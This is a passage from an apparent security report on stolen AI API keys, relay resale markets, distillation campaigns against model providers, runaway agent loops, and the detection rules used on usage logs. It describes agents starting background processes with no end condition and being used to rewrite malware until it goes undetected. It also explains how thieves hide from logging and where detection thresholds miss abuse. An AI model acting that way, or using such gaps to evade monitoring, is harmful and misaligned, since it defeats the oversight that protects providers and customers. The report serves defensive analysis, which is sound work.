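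A spending cap also stops the owner's own work when it trips, and the owner loses business. If a shop's support agent goes viral for a day, its usage record looks rather like that of a shop with a stolen key. The shop may well prefer an unexpected $2,000 bill to losing its support agent. This is a reasonable argument against providers imposing low limits on everyone. It is a much weaker argument against letting customers set their own limits, or against stopping a customer at a hundred times its usual spending until somebody confirms that the growth is real.

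### Which thefts become reports

An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it and has a reason to publish it, and both are more likely when the loss is large. A company that finds $200 of strange usage will probably just replace the key, and one that never checks its usage will pay the bill without noticing. Mandiant sees the victims who hire outside investigators, which is unusual for a small loss. OpenCode's users are a partial exception, since some of their reported losses were only a few hundred dollars, but the public learned of them because OpenCode had written to everyone affected.

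Fast thefts are also likely to be over-represented in incident reports, because a sudden surge alerts people and sets off throttling. Slow thefts like the three-week one at METR probably go unreported most often. METR found it only after the usage had grown far beyond what its evaluations could explain. If the thief had taken $50 a day from the same key, the theft might still be undetected. Wiz learned about the quiet checks on the first key, which ran at 14 to 120 calls a day, by working backwards from 800,000 calls. If nobody had bought that key, the checks might have gone unnoticed.

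The headline figures are mostly maximums. Mandiant's "up to $1 million" describes its worst case, and the published summaries don't give a median or the number of cases, so the size of a typical case is unclear. Several totals, including Wiz's, are estimates at list price, and METR's $600,000 is the value of free credits, so neither figure is the amount of money actually paid. Infobae separates these estimates from social media posts that nobody has independently verified, including one claiming that thieves used keys stored at Railway to take $371,000 in cryptocurrency.

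Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said the group was seeing only a few LLMjacking incidents at the start of 2026, but that an "ecosystem" was now emerging, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). This is decent evidence of growth because the group investigates these thefts, though some of the increase could come from victims and investigators having learned what to look for.

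Adding the published losses together would not give a reliable total. A key stolen from a hosting platform in October may have ended up in a relay that Google was also investigating, so the platform, Wiz and Mandiant could all have included the same loss in their estimates. The total would also leave out thefts that nobody reported.

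## Heavy use and runaway agents with no attacker

METR missed a three-week theft partly because its own evaluations were already large and irregular. Software faults and ordinary work can both produce bills that look like theft, so anyone writing a detection rule needs to know what heavy use looks like when there is no attacker.

### A catalogue of accidental overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects public reports of agents that spent more than their owners intended, drawn from the issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects. Khan chose projects that had at least 1,000 GitHub stars and either offered a budget setting or had already received a complaint about cost, then searched for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidate reports.

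Khan counts 63 of these 110 reports as confirmed overruns between 2023 and 2026. The other 47 are mostly requests for a spending limit, or admissions by maintainers that their project's limit was missing or broken. The count of 63 uses Khan's own grouping. Khan and a second rater agreed on 89% of reports using a separate scheme, under which 82 of the 110 are bugs.

The two raters agreed only moderately on causes, so the counts are approximate. Retry loops were the most common cause, with 27 reports, followed by missing or misleading cost figures (22), growing context (13), the lack of any spending limit (12), and agents that hand work to several sub-agents (11). The remaining 25 involved storage, images, and provider settings that the software silently dropped.

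The largest loss was about $2,150, which is most of the catalogue's dollar total. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lost $235 in four days. These losses are far smaller than the thefts in the previous section, but a company that wasted $100,000 might not describe it in a public tracker. Maintainers often fixed a fault within a day or two of the report, but by then at least one user had lost money because of it.

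Khan looked for projects with cost problems, so the catalogue can't show how common those problems are. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without cost keywords and found similar reports in 12. That suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but doesn't show how many users it affects.

### How loops start and why they continue

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. Manual review confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the projects scanned. The scanner can find only loops that are visible in the code, so the true share is probably higher. The study also didn't measure how often these loops ran away in use.

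**Retries without a limit** made up 17 of the 68. LiteRAG, for example, asks a model for a plan and asks again if it can't parse the reply or if a later check rejects the plan. It discards the parsing error and doesn't count attempts, so it keeps running as long as the model keeps writing plans it can't parse. The provider's audit log would contain no errors, because each call returns an answer and the program rejects it afterwards.

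**Missing stop conditions** often involve tools. In a project called bisheng, a loop repeats until the model answers instead of requesting another web search, and the code sets no maximum number of repeats. Hou and colleagues found 16 tool loops of this general kind. Some programs set a limit in the wrong place. If an inner agent is limited to ten turns but an outer program can restart it indefinitely, the total number of turns is still unlimited.

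A growing history makes each pass through a loop cost more, but it can also end the loop. At the growth rate in the earlier example, an agent reaches 200,000 tokens after about 200 calls, having spent $6.78 on input with caching. If that is the model's size limit, the next call fails. A retry loop that sends the same 3,000 tokens each time never reaches the limit. With 500 output tokens per call and a call every six seconds, it would cost about $238 a day at the same prices without caching, until someone stopped it. Only 19 of the 68 loops added to their history as they ran. Shortening the history can keep a loop from reaching the limit, and it can also cause problems of its own. Both Claude Code cases in Khan's catalogue involve loops in the step that summarises an overlong conversation.

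**Loops between agents** can occur without a faulty tool. One agent's message becomes the next agent's input, and the reply goes back to the first. Software that runs such conversations usually stops them at a turn limit or when an agent writes an agreed closing phrase. If the developer leaves out the turn limit, the agents can keep answering each other. Hou and colleagues found 14 such cases. Agents can also start work that continues after the conversation ends. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending them.

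### A budget that agents cannot copy

To fix this, Khan proposes a budget that a program must draw on before every model call. The program reserves a cautious estimate of the call's price and blocks the call if the budget can't cover it. After the call, it returns any unspent money to the budget.

The harder problem is sharing one budget among sub-agents. Khan gave three sub-agents a joint budget of $0.0006, when each needed to make a call costing $0.00023. All three checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending, so all three made their calls and together exceeded it. This happened in all 30 trials of this setup, and in none where the program let only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money.

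Khan's version is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or spends it twice, so a developer can't do either by accident. For a single agent, a four-line counter in Python worked just as well. The Rust feature structurally fixes only the problems in the 12 reports where a spending limit was missing, and none of the 21 projects is written in Rust.

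The program's default estimates are four to six times a call's actual cost, so it may refuse work that the budget could have covered. It can also reserve too little for reasoning models, since their hidden reasoning may exceed the output limit that the developer set.

### What heavy but ordinary use looks like

Normal use has changed so quickly that old thresholds are useless. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. The average request, counting both prompt and answer, grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 by late 2025. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year, and programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens.

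Agents send much longer prompts than this average suggests. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 11.7 million requests made over two weeks on a large platform for general-purpose agents. The median request had 70,026 input tokens and 188 output tokens. The AWS dashboard query described earlier, which finds requests with more than 2,000 input tokens and fewer than 200 output tokens, would match about half of this traffic.

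On the same platform, the busiest 5% of sessions made 56.1% of all requests, while the median session made two. Most requests in the busiest group came from sessions that people had started themselves, so a rule that flags the busiest sessions would mainly flag the platform's most active users.

Costs are just as uneven. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers, including the researchers, used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median session cost $0.61 at list prices and the mean was $9.70. One in ten cost more than $13.40, and one in a hundred more than $178. The costliest attack session that Zhang and colleagues priced, at $3.40, would not stand out among these sessions.

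Raw token counts can make ordinary work look more expensive than it is. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company that used 15.31 billion input tokens with Claude Code, about 480,000 per request, but caching cut the cost by 88.6%. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), each experimental run used about 186 million tokens, of which only 13 million were new text. An alert based on total tokens would flag such a run as a major incident.

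Use also varies by time of day and season. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. Traffic in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) was lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning and peaked in mid-afternoon. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and then declined. A baseline for a Tuesday afternoon therefore needs to come from recent Tuesday afternoons, because a yearly average would be too high for some months and too low for others.

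### Four kinds of excess in the same log

The table lists the typical signs of four possible explanations for a tenfold overnight jump in a company's model spending. No study has compared all four on the same system, so the entries for loops and batch jobs are partly inferred from how loops and batch jobs work.

| Field | Runaway loop | Batch job | Malicious tool | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
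| Source address | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usually new |
| Model mix | Usual | Usual, often one model | Usual | Often new or dearer models |
| Hours of use | Starts at any time, then runs without pause | Scheduled, often overnight | Follows the agent's own hours | Often unrelated to the owner's hours |
| Growth per call | None, or steady | None for separate calls, steady for agents | Raised if the tool pads its returns | Varies with whoever is using the key |
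| Share of errors | None to very high | Low, unless it hits a rate limit | Usually low | Varies, often with refused calls |

Source address is the best single field for finding a stolen key, because in the other three cases the company's own software makes the calls and the address doesn't change. But the address also stays the same if a thief takes over the victim's server, and it changes if the company moves its agents to new machines.

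**Model mix** is a useful signal for an application that always runs the same model, but much less useful for developers. The 43 developers in Zhu and colleagues' study used 23 models in roughly eight months. A sudden switch to many models at once is more suspicious, because a relay's customers choose different models. Runaway loops and malicious tools normally leave the model unchanged.

**Hours of use** can show whether a person or a program is making the requests, but not whether the program is hostile. Waiting for a person took up 92.3% of session time in Zhu and colleagues' data, whereas runaway loops, busy relays and scheduled jobs can all run through the night. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, 35.8% of tasks started automatically, and these were spread fairly evenly over the day. A batch job that starts at 2 a.m. every night is easy to recognise once the pattern is established, but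 not on its first run.

**Growth per call** depends heavily on the application. Zhang and colleagues added 400 to 1,000 tokens of plain padding to each tool return. When context grew in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, it grew by about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per call on average, so Zhang's padding would be hard to see there. It would stand out in a parcel-tracking agent whose normal returns are 200 tokens. Working without human supervision can also increase growth per call. *TokTier* suggests that tool output arrives in larger pieces when nobody trims it.

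Growth is also hard to calculate without a session ID. If calls from several sessions are mixed together, a rise from one call to the next may only mean that a different session made the second call. *SMetric* (2026), a study of a commercial coding service, had to reconstruct the sessions because the requests carried no identifier.

**Share of errors** is weak evidence by itself. The LiteRAG loop would produce no errors, while a program that immediately retries refused calls could produce thousands. Legitimate batch jobs and thieves can both exceed rate limits. The kind of error is more informative. Repeated refusals for models the company has never used suggest that someone is testing a key, but "rate limit exceeded" fits all four explanations.

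None of these five fields reliably separates a runaway loop from a malicious tool, because both use the right identity, address and model. A sixth field, the number of calls since a person last gave the agent an instruction, separates both from most normal work. Only 1% of the tasks that people started on Zheng and colleagues' platform made more than 39 requests. In Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, only 1% of user requests led to more than 86 further calls. A run of 500 calls without new instructions would be unusual in either setting, although a long evaluation might need that many.

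Counting calls per session would work less well, because coding sessions can stay open for days. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 1% of coding sessions had more than 1,107 calls that followed a tool result. The better count requires the application to record when a person sends a message, because the usage record for a model call doesn't normally show this.

Microsoft recommends tagging every call with its run and the part of the agent that made it. These tags also help identify batch jobs, because an analyst can ask the run's owner whether they expected the cost. The analyst needs the content log to tell a faulty loop from a malicious tool. A faulty loop continues because of the company's own code or the model's mistakes, while a malicious tool keeps returning output that prompts another step. The company should stop the run either way, but restarting it with the same tool would be safe only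 if the cause was a faulty loop.

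## What model providers see across many accounts

When a relay spreads its traffic over a thousand accounts, each one can stay under every limit and look like a small customer. The tags that help a company recognise its own batch jobs don't help identify other people's accounts. The model provider can compare all the accounts, and may notice that they share a payment card, make calls at the same moments or send versions of one prompt.

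Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. If each exchange is one call, one in a hundred of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded had more calls than that. An analyst reading a single account's records would have had little reason to investigate further.

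### How relays get their accounts

Providers keep closing relay accounts, so the operators need a steady supply of new ones. skybrian-links' *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* quotes at length from Matt Lenhard's July 2026 investigation of this trade. Operators open accounts in bulk to collect free trial credit. They pay with stolen cards, or with their own cards and then dispute the charge after using the tokens. They also use prepaid cards, presumably because a provider that bills afterwards can't collect more than the card holds. Some send their customers' prompts through other companies' poorly restricted support chatbots, the same kind that people use for free homework help, as described earlier.

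According to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about LLMs, Lenhard's main source is a Chinese-language forum thread. Lenhard's article is therefore better evidence of which methods traders use than of how much each one contributes. It is also one of the few reports of deliberate denial of wallet outside a laboratory, as it mentions attackers who send floods of simultaneous requests purely to cost a provider money.

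According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, many operators turn to stolen keys because they would lose money buying tokens at full price and reselling them at a discount. In some of its cases, thieves connected an exposed key to a relay within minutes. Thieves who have a developer's login can also remove billing limits and switch off usage alerts and logging. The victim's records may then stop just as the theft begins, while the provider's continue.

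Resellers also use promotional credit. Okta, which sells login software, examined a service called Poison Claude that openly advertised pooling AWS accounts, each of which came with a $100 sign-up bonus. It charged customers a fraction of the official price. The cloud company bears the loss, so no individual customer receives a surprise bill. A second service, Ecomagent, attributed its prices to startup credit. Anthropic gives startups between $25,000 and $100,000 of credit and Google gives AI startups up to $350,000, so one fraudulent application can be worth as much as thousands of sign-up bonuses.

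### What buyers pay and what they get

The prices vary widely, and so does what sellers promise for them.

| Offer | Advertised price | Share of list price |
|---|---|---|
| Package on a price-comparison site for relays | 425 yuan for $3,333 of Anthropic credit | Under 2% |
| Poison Claude | Per token | 5% to 15% |
| Cheapest Chinese relays | Per token | About 10% |
| silver.inc | 40% to 60% off | 40% to 60% |
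| Jet Night | About $60 a month, unlimited | Depends on use |

Lenhard puts the first offer at 13 cents per dollar of official credit, but that figure seems to come from dividing 425 yuan by $3,333 without converting the yuan to dollars. At about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the package costs $59, or less than 2 cents per dollar of credit.

A 98% discount may mean that the relay isn't delivering what it advertises. Unit 42 says that relays sell credits in their own units and may pass prompts to inferior models. The third row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, which summarises an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian attributes the low prices to stolen credentials, substituted models and the resale of customers' prompts and the models' answers as training data. A relay has access to every prompt it forwards, so an employee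 who uses one to save money on a coding agent may be giving its operator the company's source code.

The number of buyers is uncertain. Lenhard's ten busiest relays together had 3.6 million website visits a month, but one customer can visit many times. Poison Claude's operators accidentally exposed a page that listed 881 users, and Ecomagent's user count was also under 1,000. The market probably consists of a few large relays and many small ones. The software for running a relay is easy to get. According to SOCRadar, a security company, researchers at CISPA, a German cybersecurity institute, found that 11 of the 17 unofficial APIs they audited ran on one-api or a modified version of it, new-api. Willison points out that both are legitimate products for spreading requests over a pool of credentials, so detecting one doesn't prove that the credentials are stolen.

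In September 2026, Google reported that the average marketplace price of stolen AI accounts had more than doubled that year (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Google attributes the increase to rising demand, but stricter checks by providers could also raise prices by making accounts scarcer.

### Links that appear at sign-up

A fraudster who opens 500 trial accounts has to supply 500 sets of details, and usually reuses some of them. Stripe's *Free trial abuse* describes signals the company looks for, such as a new trial starting soon after another expires on the same device or network, one card paying for several sign-ups in quick succession, or a card's country not matching the location of the IP address. Abusers also tend to use the most expensive feature within seconds, while a curious new customer usually looks around first.

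Each of these signals also flags honest people, such as travellers who sign up from abroad and families who share cards. Endigest, summarizing Stripe's data, reports that blocking virtual cards (temporary card numbers) no longer works well because many legitimate customers now use them for privacy.

The same summary links 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies to suspected multi-account abuse. Stripe says its detector predicts free-trial abuse with 90% accuracy. This is one of the few error figures that any company in this market publishes, but it means little without the share of honest customers that the detector flags. Suppose that 74 of every 1,000 sign-ups are abusive and the detector classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would catch about 67 abusers and wrongly flag about 93 honest customers, while a detector that flagged nobody would be right 92.6% of the time. This example is only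 illustrative, because Stripe may define accuracy differently and the 7.4% covers sign-ups in general, not only free trials.

According to daily.dev's summary, Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI businesses in two months and estimated that this saved $4.4 million. That is about $8 per trial, so this kind of abuse becomes expensive through volume.

Shared IP addresses are a less reliable way to link accounts than they used to be. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 IP addresses at an AI video company over three years. That average of about 420 per address made the attempts easy to find. But Okta warns that abusers can also send traffic through ordinary home internet connections, which a company can't block without losing real customers.

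Stricter identity checks help, but they also create a market for ways around them. In ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian writes that location blocks, phone verification, card requirements and live face checks have each produced such a trade, including the harvesting of strangers' biometric data. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that some new customers would have to provide a government ID and a live selfie. Lenhard expects such checks to push abuse towards companies that build applications on the models. A shop with an open support chatbot could then see more abuse even as the model providers see less.

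### Distillation and the traces it leaves

Once accounts are in use, the provider can compare their traffic as well as their sign-up details. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training models on Claude's answers, and described in unusual detail how it found them.

The DeepSeek accounts generated over 150,000 exchanges. Their identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods suggested to Anthropic that someone was balancing one workload across them. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others had it grade answers against a set of criteria, which is useful for training another model by reinforcement learning. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at the company.

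Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came through hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the operation harder to recognise. Anthropic connected the accounts by matching request details with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign was the largest, at over 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic caught it in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of the campaign's traffic to it within 24 hours.

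Some prompts looked harmless. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

The table gives the main signals with innocent explanations for each, which are inferred from how customers ordinarily use these services.

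| Signal | What the provider sees | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Many accounts with one payment method | A university or agency paying for its members |
| Network | Many accounts calling from the same servers | An office, a VPN or a legitimate gateway |
| Timing | Accounts whose traffic rises and falls together | Scheduled jobs that start on the hour |
| Prompt template | Variations of one prompt from many accounts | A popular app that sends the same instructions for every user |
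| Request details | Information that matches a known person or company | An employee of a rival trying the product |
| Narrow focus | Nearly all requests exercise one ability | A specialised product |

A combination of similarities across accounts is much harder to explain innocently than a single one. A popular app might explain why accounts share a template, but its users wouldn't normally share a payment card and all work on the same narrow task.

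If each exchange used 2,000 input tokens at $3 per million and 1,000 output tokens at $15 per million, it would have cost 2.1 cents. At that rate, DeepSeek's exchanges would have cost about $3,150 in total, which an AI company might spend on testing a rival's product. MiniMax's would have cost about $273,000, which is harder to explain as testing. The requests for written-out reasoning are evidence against testing even at DeepSeek's scale. But none of these numbers measures how much the resulting models improved, so they can't support Anthropic's statement that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

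The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a similar attempt on Gemini, a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make the model reveal its full reasoning, which it normally shows users only as a summary. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks and told Gemini to reason in the user's language. Google inferred that the senders wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English, and says its systems recognised the attack in real time.

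By September, according to Mitchell, Google was reporting that distillation campaigns occurred regularly and that some exceeded 100 million prompts across text, images, audio and video. That is a thousand times the size of February's example, but the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because Google chose the earlier campaign to illustrate a technique. At the hypothetical 2.1 cents each, 100 million prompts would cost $2.1 million, which would be a good reason to use other people's credentials. Google found compromised credentials among the sources, along with fraudulent accounts.

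Two practices make these campaigns harder to detect. The first is mixing distillation prompts with unrelated customers' requests, which Anthropic found in a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The mixture makes each account look less narrowly focused, and closing the accounts also cuts off people who only wanted cheap access. The second is selling relay logs. SOCRadar reports that several collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, appear to come from proxy logs. If a relay saves and sells ordinary programmers' conversations, the provider sees only normal programming requests.

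### Agents that carry out attacks

Providers also find customers, or thieves using customers' accounts, who run agents to break into other organisations. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group had Claude carry out attacks largely by itself, sending requests faster than a person could. That speed showed that a program was sending them, but it wouldn't distinguish an attack from normal work today, because any coding agent can send requests faster than its owner can type.

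Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the method from the espionage campaign has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In most of the cyber operations in the report, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

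One group, which Anthropic links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it was no longer detected. The human operator mostly revised the agents' instruction files. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used agents to take more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

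The same criminals stole AI API keys from a target's software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key undermines the provider's main advantage, because the account's payment details and history belong to an innocent customer. The provider can notice that the account is being used for different work, but closing it further harms the customer whose key was stolen.

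In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected China-linked group had used two agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike is the tool server that a visitor connected to one of Zenity's decoys. The attackers combined it with a memory store of the agent's findings, so the agent could choose its next tool by itself. They used Strix to test and confirm weaknesses.

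A faster case followed in September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), attackers broke into an organisation's cloud account and built a system there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The system collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing its errors and changing its IP addresses without an operator. Its traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses.

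Google also said it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. The two findings are compatible because a person broke into the cloud account and wrote the instructions before the agents took over. "Without an operator" describes the hours when the system was running, and a defender who has only those hours to respond may not care much who set it up.

Providers miss some of these attacks. Google suspects that another China-linked group, UNC6508, installed freely downloadable models inside its victims' cloud accounts, where no model provider could monitor the prompts. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards. The safeguards may be only part of the explanation, because Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended, and attackers who buy discounted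 access may not get the newest model.

### Choosing what to publish

Anthropic says that the cases in its September report are the most notable ones and not typical misuse, so they show what attackers can do but not how common any kind of abuse is. Anthropic also names the three Chinese companies with "high confidence" and says that industry partners saw some of the same actors. It has published exchange counts and descriptions of the evidence but not the request details, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The evidence for the relay market is stronger because Google, Okta, Unit 42 and Lenhard reached similar conclusions from different sources, though Okta and Unit 42 sell defences against it.

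Whether distillation is called an "attack" also depends on who is describing it. Google calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft, but also sells tools that customers can use to distil models with permission. Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models. Fortune (2026) treated Anthropic's accusations as part of a dispute over where standard industry practice begins, and wrote that Anthropic alleged violations of corporate law. In its post, Anthropic makes the narrower charge that the campaigns breached its terms of service and regional restrictions. It also cites them in support of limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already favoured. Even if learning from a rival's answers is not theft, fake accounts and stolen keys harm providers and customers.

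Providers can reasonably object to publishing more detail, because an operator who learns that matching payment cards gave away DeepSeek's accounts can use different cards next time. Relays adapt quickly even without such help. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a relay in Anthropic's September report that served dozens of life-science researchers in a country where Claude isn't available. The relay sent its traffic through the United States and used a service option under which Anthropic doesn't keep customers' text. Anthropic discovered the relay after an automatic filter blocked one request for help with dangerous virus research. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned with new identities within days.

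Sharing indicators privately is a sensible compromise, and Anthropic says it does this with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Public lists also help victims, because a company can search last month's audit log for an IP address even if thieves abandoned it within minutes. Unit 42 published a dozen addresses that had made malicious calls.

The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason for withholding error rates. Okta reports that Anthropic built a fingerprinting system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, and later said it would remove the system because it had developed other methods. Honest customers in those time zones would want to know how often such a system flags people like them. A provider could publish how many accounts it closed for suspected abuse and how many it restored on appeal. The second number would understate the mistakes, because many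 wrongly banned customers never appeal. Neither number would help a relay operator work out which signal to change.

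## Published detection rules for usage logs

A model provider can compare thousands of accounts, but a customer has to recognise a theft or a runaway agent from its own logs. Security companies publish *detection rules* for this purpose. A rule is a saved search that runs on a schedule over recent log entries and raises an alert when they meet a condition. Elastic, Splunk and Datadog sell software that stores logs and runs such rules. Palo Alto Networks sells monitoring with built-in alerts, and Prowler makes a scanner that checks cloud accounts for security problems.

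Most of their rules for model abuse cover Amazon Bedrock, probably because the first published thefts happened there. These rules don't help much when the stolen key was issued directly by an AI developer, as METR's was.

### Testing a stolen key

Someone with a stolen key usually wants to know which models it can run. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) matches when one long-term access key (identified by the prefix `AKIA`) is used to list Bedrock's models and then to call a model within 15 minutes, and both requests succeed. Production software normally runs under a role with temporary credentials, so it is unusual for a long-term key to be used for both. The rule would miss a thief who has temporary credentials or already knows which model to call.

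Some thieves test a key with a deliberately invalid request, as Brucato's intruders did in 2024. Datadog's *AWS Bedrock Enumeration via ValidationException* detects a spike in requests that fail with the error code `ValidationException` and a message mentioning `max_tokens_to_sample`, an older name for the length limit in requests to Claude models. It misses invalid values for other settings, which produce the same code with a different message. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Validation Exception Errors by a Single User* matches the code with any message and triggers on more than three such errors from one identity in a minute. Elastic rates it high severity, but the rule depends on the content log, which many companies don't have.

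A key that lacks permission produces refusals instead. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Invoke Model Access Denied* reports every refused call in the audit log, with no minimum count. It searches for the error code `AccessDenied`, while a comparable Elastic rule also matches `AccessDeniedException`, so a team should check which code its own logs contain. Splunk's search covers only one of Bedrock's four common calls for running a model.

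Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* (2024) alerts only after more than three refusals for the same model, so someone who tries ten forbidden models once each triggers no alert. Counting how many different models each identity was denied would catch this and better fit the pattern of key testing that decoys have recorded.

### Unlocking models and hiding the evidence

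If a model isn't available in an account, a thief may try to unlock it. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Foundation Model Access Attempt* (2026) matches refused attempts, such as submitting the form that describes a customer's intended use. Elastic calls the attempt a "high-signal indicator" but gives the rule low severity, so its alerts are easy to overlook. In CrowdStrike's case the intruder had administrator rights and the form went through, so only a rule for successful requests, such as Elastic's companion rule, would have helped.

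Thieves may also remove the evidence. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete Model Invocation Logging Configuration* matches any deletion of the content log's settings. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* also matches when someone overwrites the settings, because an intruder could send the logs to storage that the victim doesn't watch. The same command also turns logging on for the first time, so a company that enables its content log, as usually advised, should expect a high-severity alert.

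The two rules differ more in speed. Elastic's runs every five minutes. By default, Splunk's runs once an hour and skips the latest ten minutes, so it finds a deletion 10 to 70 minutes after it happens. At the rate of Jet Night's supplier, $125,000 an hour, a 70-minute delay would cost about $146,000 and a five-minute delay about $10,000. Neither figure includes the time AWS takes to deliver the log entry or someone takes to read the alert.

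Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* covers the newer keys that AWS issues for Bedrock alone. The audit log marks every call made with one of these keys. The rule matches destructive actions even when AWS refuses them, because an ordinary application has little reason to attempt them. AWS's own monitoring service, GuardDuty, also analyses the audit log for suspicious changes, such as a user logging in from a new location and removing Bedrock's content filters.

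Prowler's *No potential LLM jacking activity detected in CloudTrail* check counts how many different model functions one identity uses. Prowler lists 12 functions, including listing models, accepting a model's terms, reading the logging settings and running a model. The check fails if an identity uses at least five of them (more than 40%) in 24 hours.

The number of calls doesn't affect Prowler's check, which measures the share of 12 listed functions that a user calls. A thief who makes a million calls to one of them uses 8% of the list and passes. The list also omits Converse, a common call for running a model. An administrator setting up Bedrock in an afternoon might list the models, check availability, submit the form, accept the terms and make a test call, which would trigger a finding that Prowler rates critical. Prowler's version for Microsoft's Azure cloud has 20 functions and a 10%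 threshold, so using three is enough to trigger a finding. An ordinary application that answers questions about documents could reach three by listing models, indexing text and generating replies.

### Spikes in requests

Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* compares ten minutes of requests to a model with a baseline learned from 30 days of audit logs, and needs at least 14 days before it can raise an alert. It works with AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, while most of these rules cover fewer providers. It suits bursts like the one CrowdStrike described better than slow theft, because the requests of a thief who stays for weeks gradually become part of the baseline.

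Palo Alto Networks rates the basic alert as low severity and one variation as medium. After an alert, a five-day deduplication period suppresses repeats of the same activity. Most of the thefts timed earlier in this report lasted less than five days, so a victim might get one low-severity alert for the whole theft. The alert is also based on the number of requests, which is a poor guide to cost.

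A fixed threshold needs no training period. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026) matches when one identity makes 500 or more successful calls to one model within a short window. Elastic designed it to detect attempts to work out whether particular data was in a model's training set, which take hundreds of similar queries, but heavy use of a stolen key would also raise the count. Wiz's first stolen key would have stayed far below 500 during the quiet days before heavy use began, but it then averaged about 440 calls a minute, so it would have passed the threshold in a little over a minute.

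Elastic warns that agents, chat applications and evaluations routinely exceed any fixed threshold, so the threshold needs adjusting for each company. The rule does avoid the double counting of streamed calls described earlier. It ignores audit entries without request parameters, and the extra event that AWS writes after a streamed call has none.

Elastic's *Potential Denial of Azure OpenAI ML Service* (2025) triggers on at least ten chat requests in one minute with an average length of 5,000 or more. The log field measures the request's length, not its token count. If it counts characters, 5,000 is only about 1,250 tokens of English. In that case, four customers asking the parcel agent from the first section at once would trigger the rule, because the agent sends three calls per customer with prompts of 2,000 tokens or more.

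### Working through Elastic's token rule

Elastic's *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* (2024) comes closest to measuring cost. Every ten minutes it reads the last hour of Bedrock's content log and groups the calls by identity. An identity qualifies if its largest prompt is over 5,000 tokens, it made more than 10 calls, and its average response is over 500 tokens. The rule then calculates a score:

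```
score = (largest prompt / 1,000) × calls × (average response / 500)
```

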